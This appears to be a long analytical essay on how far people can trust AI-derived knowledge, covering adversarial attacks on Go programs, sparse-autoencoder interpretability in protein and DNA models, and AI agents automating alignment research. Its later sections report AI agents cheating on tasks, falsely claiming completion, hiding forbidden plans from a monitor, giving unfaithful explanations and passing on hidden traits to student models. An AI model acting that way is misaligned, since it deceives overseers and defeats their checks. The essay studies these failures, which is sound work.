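KataGo is a freely available Go program that, like AlphaZero, learned mainly by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won without playing Go well, and human amateurs could easily beat it.

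The trick relies on the rule for capturing. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker starts with a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. A competent human would see the danger and save the ring, but KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved. One plausible explanation is that the network evaluates a group by passing information from stone to stone, which goes wrong when the stones form a loop.

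People could learn the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo. It also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) by training a new attacker against each improved program.

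| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions built to show the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. So the researchers couldn't eliminate this kind of mistake through training, even though they knew what to look for and could produce as many examples as they liked.

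AlphaZero could have similar faults. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) noted in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the grandmaster study, that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to deliberately altered positions. This makes the scoring of the grandmasters' puzzles a little less reliable than it looks.

### Deferring to a stronger player

A simple argument for trusting a superhuman chess program is based on its rating. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that Stockfish is rated about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. Taken at face value, the gap means that Carlsen at his best could expect to score about one point in 100 games. If he and Stockfish choose different moves, Stockfish's is much more likely to be right, and we can conclude this without knowing why the program chose it.

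The argument works for ordinary games, but KataGo shows why it doesn't extend to every position. A rating summarises results against the opponents a program has met, and hardly any of KataGo's had built rings. Its rating was just as poor a guide to how it would handle rings as a weather model's average score is to how it will handle Category 5 storms. The danger is greater in Go because an opponent, unlike the weather, can look for the weakness and exploit it in every game.

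Amateurs judged ring positions better than the superhuman Go program KataGo did. A human partner who could recognise a threatened ring would have saved KataGo from losing to a program that amateurs could beat. This contrasts with Asimov Press's claim that after AlphaZero a human partner added nothing to a chess engine, though that may be true of normal games between engines. The essay also reports that the World Computer Chess Championship ended in 2024 because, in its organisers' words, making the top programs stronger "has no real research value", but attacking such programs clearly did have research value in Go.

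A stronger player's advice may also be suited to a different problem from the one its user faces. Jacobs describes how some young grandmasters choose moves that engines rate as slightly inferior, because the ratings are based on perfect replies, which human opponents don't always find. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu won a game after playing a move that engines had long rated as flawed. He had good reason both to prepare with an engine and to depart from its advice.

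Scientists have less reason than chess players to defer to a system because of its strength. A chess game ends with a result that both sides accept, so a program can earn a rating over thousands of games, but no similar rating exists for finding laws of nature. If researchers can build a program to search for a system's weaknesses and it finds none, that is better evidence of the system's reliability than another thousand ordinary wins, though it only covers attacks like those the program tried.

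## Looking for biological knowledge inside trained models

Biologists have trained neural networks on millions of protein sequences and on genomes from every branch of life. These networks may contain patterns that no biologist has noticed, and some researchers hope to find them by examining the networks' internal activity. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, rather than extracting concepts one at a time as in the chess experiment. So far, researchers have mostly recovered facts that biologists already knew. In 2026 they also extracted a hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease from a model, and part of that hypothesis may be new.

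### Why single neurons are hard to read

Checking which inputs activate each neuron sometimes helps explain a network, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity instead of its own neuron. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition in small networks in 2022.

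Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three properties of a residue in a protein: whether it binds zinc, whether it lies in the cell membrane and whether it forms a sulphur bridge to another residue. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but the network can spread three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- Zinc: (1, 0)
- Membrane: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Bridge: (−0.5, −0.87)

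The first neuron rises for zinc and falls equally for membrane and bridge, so its value alone can't distinguish the last two. If a residue had all three properties equally, the three directions would cancel, leaving no signal in the layer. The arrangement works only because such properties are rare and seldom occur together.

Larger layers have room for many more features. Two random directions in a layer of 320 neurons typically have a cosine of about 0.06 (0 means perpendicular), so the layer can hold far more than 320 features with little interference.

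### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder takes the list x of a layer's activity and converts it into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are tables of trained weights, bₑ and b_d are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training makes this loss as small as it can:

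L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty for every active feature, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. Software usually keeps each column of W_d at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging the columns.

In the two-neuron example, a membrane residue of strength 2 gives x = (−1, 1.73). Suppose training has found the three directions and set the constants to zero. The encoder calculates −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into f = (0, 2, 0). The decoder rebuilds x exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, which with λ = 0.1 is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The list f = (1, 3, 1) would also rebuild x exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel, but its loss would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The penalty therefore gives the description with one active feature the lower loss.

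If the same residue also binds zinc with strength 2, the encoder gives f = (1, 1, 0). It identifies the right two features but halves their strength. Sparse autoencoders are less accurate when features occur together, as related biological properties often do.

Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each one and give it a label afterwards.

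### Features that match the textbooks

Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford applied the method to proteins in *InterPLM* (2024). They studied ESM-2, a network trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences and used in the structure predictor ESMFold. They compared the features they found with annotations in a protein database, such as binding sites and functional domains. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons up to 15, as one would expect if the network stores most concepts in superposition.

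Almost by definition, the features that matched annotations represent things biologists already knew. Simon and Zou also found features that looked coherent but matched no annotation, and these are candidates for something new. In the best independent check, a feature for a short pattern called the Nudix box was active on a protein whose database entry did not mention one, and a second database confirmed that the pattern was there. The feature had correctly identified an omission in the first database, but it had not revealed new biology.

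Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, including researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire, described its features in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025). Some features marked the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep in the final messenger RNA, and introns, the parts they cut out. Others corresponded to helices and sheets in proteins. One was active on prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections.

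In 2005, biologists worked out where the spacers come from, but nobody had labelled them for Evo 2. The match is good evidence that the model learned something real about genomes. The researchers also used the exon and intron features to annotate the woolly mammoth genome, which the model had not seen. This test was not very demanding, because mammoth genes closely resemble elephant genes.

### Objections to the features

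In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models, whose weights were random. Many of the resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as features from trained models. Random weights scramble the input but don't destroy its structure, so the same word still produces a similar pattern each time. Features that look meaningful are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned something.

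However, features from untrained networks tend to be simple. Many track particular words, while trained networks also have more abstract features. Simon and Zou ran a similar control by shuffling ESM-2's weights. The autoencoder still found features for individual amino acids, but not for complex concepts such as binding sites. This supports their main result, but it also means that a new feature needs such a control before anyone credits it to training, especially if it tracks a simple property of the input.

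Other critics compare sparse autoencoders with simpler tools, such as linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen concept. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried both on 113 data sets, including cases with scarce or mislabelled data where the autoencoders should have had an advantage. The autoencoders did not consistently beat the simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes were also better at detecting harmful requests, and announced in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

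Defenders of sparse autoencoders can correctly answer that a probe finds only what somebody has already thought to look for. But a biologist who wants to detect known binding sites should probably still use a probe, so the case for sparse autoencoders depends on whether they lead to new discoveries.

Labels can also make a feature look cleaner than it is. Simon and Zou counted a match when a feature had an F1 score above 0.5. In its ordinary form, which they modified slightly for features that cover whole domains, this score combines precision and recall:

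F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active on 100 residues, 60 of which bind zinc, and the proteins contain 120 zinc-binding residues in total. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.55, so it would pass. Yet 40 percent of the residues that activate this "zinc-binding feature" don't bind zinc, and the feature misses half of the residues that do. Someone who checked only the ten strongest activations might not notice these errors.

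Researchers can test a feature's label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new sequences. Simon and Zou had a language model describe many features and make such predictions, which usually agreed well with the actual activity. They also changed features directly. Strengthening one linked to the regular spacing of glycine in collagen-like proteins made ESM-2 predict glycine at other positions in the pattern. This result is better evidence that the model uses the feature than a label is, though it adds nothing to what biologists know about collagen.

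### A hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release DNA into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and it tends to break between them. A typical fragment is about 167 base pairs long, with 147 around the spool and the rest in a short linker. Many fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active.

The company Prima Mente trained a network called Pleiades, with 7 billion weights, on human DNA and its methylation. Its researchers then trained a classifier on Pleiades's internal activity to detect Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. They could not tell which signals it used, and thousands were possible. Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, worked with them to find out. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's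 Biomarkers* describes the process, in outline, as follows:

1. The researchers trained probes on the activity that the classifier received. The probes could accurately recover each fragment's length and methylation, but did less well on where in the genome it came from.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same activity.
3. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
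4. They defined seven readable measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to wrap a spool. They calculated these for 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478 candidates.
5. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people, kept the 11 candidates that their selection procedure chose at least 90 times in 100, and combined them in a logistic regression.

The researchers tested the new classifier on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, and built others in the same way from signals that earlier research had reported:

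| Inputs to the readable classifier | AUC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length seems to carry some information, but its interval runs from barely better than guessing to excellent. The intervals for the three single signals also overlap so much that their ranking could be due to chance. Out of 2,478 useless measures, about 124 would differ between patients and controls by chance at the usual 5 percent level. Resampling the same 81 people only partly guards against this, because many of the chance differences among them recur in the resamples. The evidence for the result therefore comes mostly from the 25 new people.

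The classifier had an AUC of 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease and their controls. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned some quirk of the original blood samples would also fail on a different data set.

Goodfire calls fragment length a novel class of biomarker for Alzheimer's, and its researchers had expected methylation to dominate. But *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* (Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova, 2025) cites a 2020 abstract whose title already reports a difference in fragmentation between patients and controls. Several researchers behind that abstract later worked on *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025), a study of 35 patients and 35 controls. The median fragment was 167 base pairs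 long in patients and 165 in controls, a difference that could easily be chance. This neither supports nor contradicts Goodfire's result, which compares regions of the genome within each person.

It is also unclear how much the sparse autoencoder contributed. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to detect tumours, and anyone who had thought to compare the three kinds of signal in the table could have found that length performed best without looking inside Pleiades. Goodfire's more modest claim, that interpretability helps researchers decide which hypotheses to test first, is reasonable. The mathematicians studying knots got similar help from their network.

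Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model). This is premature, since the research post calls the work an early proof of concept. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* describes the biomarkers as still undergoing experimental validation, with a publication to follow. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported a clinical study at 15 UK sites that may provide a larger test of Pleiades itself.

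### Faithful to the model or true of the world

Even if Goodfire is right about what the classifier uses, this may not be a fact about Alzheimer's disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists' understanding is usually limited by "link uncertainty" rather than by a model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

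Two of her examples are equally opaque image classifiers. One recognises skin cancer. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is malignant, so the network can add to their understanding. The other was supposed to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its makers connected it to a theory about hormones before birth. There is little independent evidence for that connection, and the photographs may differ in grooming or in how people present themselves. Seeing every calculation inside the second network would not supply the missing evidence.

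Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, build on Sullivan's work to criticise a common inference. Scientists train a reliable model, obtain a faithful explanation of it, meaning one that correctly reports what the model relies on, and conclude that the world works the same way. Their argument against this is roughly:

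1. A test of reliability compares a model's outputs with what happened.
2. A test of faithfulness compares an explanation with the model.
3. Two models can give the same outputs by different internal routes, only one of which resembles how the phenomenon works.
4. Both models can pass the test of reliability, and each can have a faithful explanation.
5. So passing both tests doesn't show that the explanation describes the phenomenon.

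The orbit networks illustrate the third step. If one of them relied on Kepler's ellipses, a faithful account of it would not mention force. The argument applies even to a complete map of a network's circuits, because the added detail would still describe only the network.

Testing on more data often helps, as it did when the COVID-19 networks failed at new hospitals. But suppose sick patients everywhere lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones. A network that relies on posture would then pass tests at every hospital. Oh and Jin point out that one sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether the network is detecting posture or disease. In this example, such a patient never turns up by chance, so somebody who knows something about the disease has to arrange the case.

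Developers could instead build known causes into the model, as the researchers who recovered Newton's law built in the idea of a force. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model might describe the world, but they argue that the developers, not the tests, supplied that part of the knowledge.

The argument is sound, but Oh and Jin overstate one step when they claim that credentials which could equally accompany a false belief can't justify a true one. Most scientific evidence is fallible in this way. A clinical trial, for example, can produce a lucky result. If biologists followed up 100 features from reliable models and 60 proved to reflect real biology, they would have some reason to trust the next feature before testing it. That reason would come from the record of follow-up experiments, so Oh and Jin could still say that it came from outside the model. In biology, that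 record is too short to give a useful success rate.

### What would settle the Alzheimer's case

Fragment lengths might differ because the disease changes which cells die and how their DNA breaks up, or because laboratories handled the patients' blood differently. When blood cells burst in a tube, for example, they release long DNA that mixes with the short fragments. Macías and colleagues found that unusually long DNA of this sort was a major source of variation in their samples and was correlated with the methylation they measured. It made up 55 percent of the DNA from patients and 42 percent from controls, a gap that may be due to chance (p = 0.07). If something similar happened in the data behind Pleiades, Goodfire's features would still correctly indicate that the classifier relied on fragment length.

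The patients and controls were well matched for age and sex, and Goodfire ranked the regions within each person instead of using their absolute values. If poor handling shortened all of someone's fragments by five base pairs, the ranking by average length would stay the same. The OPTIMA samples also differed in how they were collected and sequenced. But handling could affect some regions more than others, and both groups came from Oxford. Goodfire acknowledges that a confounder may explain why fragment length is predictive, and that establishing a biological mechanism would require experiments.

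Oh and Jin's X-ray example suggests two ways to test whether sample handling explains the difference. A laboratory could split a blood sample in two, leave one half standing for several hours and see whether the 11 measures change. It could also collect new samples from patients and controls under one protocol, with staff who don't know the diagnoses. If the two groups still differed, handling would be a much less likely explanation.

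How much more anyone needs to know depends on how the finding will be used. For a blood test, a reliable difference in a large and varied population might be enough, whatever causes it. Prima Mente also wants to find drug targets, and for that it matters whether shorter fragments reflect something that drives the disease or only a late effect of it. Even a confirmed difference in fragment length would not meet Beisbart's standard for an explanation, which must contain something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and which scientists must have a justification for accepting.

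### Amodei's case for urgency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people were in a race to understand AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. He thought systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. His main concern was safety, but he also noted that the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins often give biologists no insight, and he hoped interpretability would change this.

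His own figures show that much work remained. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its medium-sized models, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. A month earlier, the company had published a method for tracing how features combine to produce an answer. Its researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

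Progress since then has been uneven. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to methods it could test on practical problems. In biology, the Alzheimer's work went beyond matching features to a database and produced a hypothesis that other laboratories can test, though the evidence for it is still slight.

Safety researchers have one advantage over biologists here. If they want to know whether a model has a hidden goal, they are studying the model itself, so a faithful explanation of it answers their question. Both groups have to establish that an explanation is faithful, which is difficult, but biologists then also have to test in the laboratory whether what the model learned is true of biology.

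## Safety research produced by AI systems that might mislead

AI companies have begun to use their models to do safety research on other models. In August 2026 Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure (behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users intend). The agents' fixes scored well and beat those of experienced human researchers. Anthropic may eventually want such agents to align their own successors, and people would then depend on findings from a source that could mislead them.

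### Ten failures

| Failure | What the agents tried to stop a model from doing |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user disagrees |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Contradicting, under pressure, what it otherwise gives as true |
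| Hallucination | Making claims that a source document doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a method, and used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and code before trying again. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, read their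 code to enforce these rules.

### How Chen and colleagues measured success

On each benchmark, or standard set of test questions, the score depends on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the training closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

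Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. The method did much worse on two other benchmarks for the same failure, closing 2 percent of the gap on one and widening it by 12 percent on the other.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap in the main runs. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods mostly still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in tests with Petri. In Petri, one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge grades the response.

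But higher benchmark scores didn't always mean safer behaviour. Petri rates deception from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a model trained with a method from the middle of the agents' rankings scored 5.4, and one trained with the winning method scored 5.7, so moving from the middle of the rankings to the top brought no measurable improvement.

The fixes also reduced the ability to follow precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. They still passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

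### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down each idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

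Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans 20 percent, but this compares the best method from each AI run with the average human idea. It also reports a much smaller lead for Claude's best method, which did 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

The agents could also test about 150 methods, while the humans could not test any. Testing many methods raises the best score partly through luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, we would still expect the highest score to be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods and then refine what the agents find.

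### Could people say why the fixes worked?

People could at least read the methods the AI agents developed. Before seeing any results, each agent had to explain in its short paper why it expected its method to work. It couldn't change the explanation afterwards, and a second AI monitor rejected papers that didn't match the code. Most methods were also variations on published ones. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method were both based on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

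But an agent's explanation is only a hypothesis, and a good score doesn't confirm it. The winning deception method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement, for example about a country's capital, and the other a false one. According to the agent's paper, the model would have to learn to respond to whether the statement was true. The model might instead have learned a cruder habit of disagreeing with certain kinds of claim, and benchmark scores can't fully rule this out.

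Chen and colleagues got further with sycophancy by repeating the search with some techniques forbidden. When agents could train the model only on example answers, their best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap. When they could also train it to match the answer probabilities of a copy of itself, they closed 18.7 percent. Without restrictions, they closed 26.4 percent, mostly by adjusting the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, a technique called activation steering. From one run under each condition, people know roughly which techniques mattered for this one failure, but not what changed inside the trained model.

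### Why a drug candidate is easier to trust

Nobody knew why a neural network had scored halicin highly, but training had rewarded the network only for predicting whether bacteria would grow, and a convincing shortlist couldn't affect whether they died. An agent that writes research reports may have learned to produce whatever its graders approve of. It could also have its own goals and advance them by getting people to accept a wrong conclusion. A machine-checked proof avoids this problem because the proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whatever the motives of the proof's author.

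Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI-run safety research could go badly wrong even if no agent has a hidden goal. Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The researchers cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29 percent of the time.

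The tests are also less direct. Researchers could give halicin to an infected mouse, but developers can't safely put a dangerous AI system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as benchmarks and staged conversations, and judge how much these reveal about the system's behaviour in use. They can't check these judgements against known answers, and Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors in them.

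Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid relying on such judgements. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decided whether a fix worked. The later version refers only to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, and drops "Reliably" from the title. This is an improvement because fallible people chose the benchmarks. In the Petri tests, Claude models both invented the situations and graded the responses, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could affect the fix, the monitoring and the test.

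### The arithmetic of spot checks

If agents produce more findings than people can examine, people might check a random sample. Suppose there are N findings, of which b are bad, and reviewers check n of them. If a check always recognises a bad finding, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For 1,000 findings, this gives:

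| Bad findings | Chance that 50 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 50 | 93% | 57 |

Random checks work well for detecting whether a large share of the findings is bad, but they can easily miss a few bad ones. Missing a few is often acceptable in drug discovery, where a bad candidate wastes a laboratory test. A single bad safety finding could do far more damage if a company relied on it to release a powerful system.

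These figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every bad finding they examine. If they recognise only one in five, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad findings drops from 40 percent to about 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons to expect imperfect checks. The remaining mistakes would be those reviewers tend to miss, and AI mistakes may not resemble the human ones reviewers know how to look for.

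Errors may also occur together. Suppose ten papers support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but 10 percent if the papers all rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false. Findings from copies of the same model, trained on the same data, are especially likely to share assumptions.

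Reviewers could check the most important findings instead of a random sample. This is sensible if people can work out for themselves which findings the conclusion depends on. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an agent selects the findings, people have to trust its selection instead.

### Traits passed on through numbers

A reviewer can also examine the right material carefully and find nothing wrong with it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through text that has no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

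1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that harmful tendencies could spread in this way as well as a taste for cats. They explained the effect by the weights that the two models share at the start. In simplified form, let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the table J records how much each output responds to each weight. Training the student to match those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd.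 To see whether this brings it closer to the teacher, one multiplies the step by d:

d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher, even if the inputs are only numbers. The student may therefore pick up other things that depend on the same weights, such as the preference for cats. This guarantee doesn't hold if the two models started with unrelated weights.

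Cloud and colleagues accordingly found that transfer through numbers largely failed between different base models, meaning models that developers had trained separately from the start. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined this condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose training histories are public. They counted how many students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group:

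| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer doesn't strictly require shared starting weights, but it is usually much weaker without them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found the same pattern using a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent. Skills can spread too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27 to 60 percent after it trained on a better letter-counter's answers to other questions, while a student built on a different base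 model did not improve.

The effect can also fail within one model. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, and it mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 13 percent, close to the 9 percent before training. They used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. The effect weakened when this set was too small or too large, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), traits that researchers couldn't induce by activation steering, such as a love of raccoons, didn't transfer either.

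These conditions make subliminal learning fragile, but it is still relevant to the August study. About three-quarters of the agents' methods trained a model on text that the same model had generated, and many of the best sycophancy methods used a steered copy as the teacher. Hidden transfer is strongest in that situation. Nobody has shown that it happened in the study, and if it did, it could have helped by passing on more of the copy's resistance to flattery than its answers show. Either way, a reviewer can't assume that a model will learn only what a person can see in its training data. Tang and colleagues found that in some models the frequencies of the numbers alone carried 40 to 92 percent of the effect, and nobody would notice those frequencies by reading the lists.

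### Reasons that don't match the calculation

When a reviewer asks a model to explain how it reached a result, the explanation may not match what the model computed. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features roughly estimated the total while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human texts, separately from learning to add.

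Models also leave things that influenced their answers out of their written reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others at Anthropic put hints to the answer in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

After the runs in the August study, a monitor read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. But in eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer by giving reasons that differed from those in its written reasoning. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report as the best came from a cheating attempt.

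Researchers found these attempts because the agents wrote down their intentions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but notes this may not hold for future models. If an agent's written reasoning can omit a hint that changed its answer, it could presumably also omit a plan, so 2.4 percent is best read as a minimum.

### Learning from a model without taking its advice

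One proposal, known as "microscope AI", is for people to study what a model has learned instead of asking it for conclusions. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes the idea, which Olah, an interpretability researcher, favoured. Developers would train a network to predict some body of data, and people would then examine its internal activity to find out what it had learned. They would use this knowledge themselves, much as a biologist uses what she sees through a microscope. A model used this way doesn't choose what to tell anyone, which removes one opportunity to mislead. It is safer still if training never rewarded the model for how people reacted to its outputs.

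The chess experiment by Schut and colleagues was a small trial of this idea. Nobody could put the concepts they found into words, which seems to be the main difficulty. Sparse autoencoders have so far mostly recovered facts that biologists already knew. Reading a model is also slow, and a company would be under pressure to skip it if its rivals simply followed their models' advice. Finally, a network may not contain the knowledge people want, as with the one that predicted orbits without learning gravity.

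The post also describes a way to test the tools before anyone relies on them. In an "auditing game", one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another has to find out what changed by looking inside the network, without seeing its mistakes. Researchers could examine the model in the August study in a similar way, looking for evidence that the deception fix really made it respond to truth. This would be harder than the game, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

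### Answers that weaker checkers can follow

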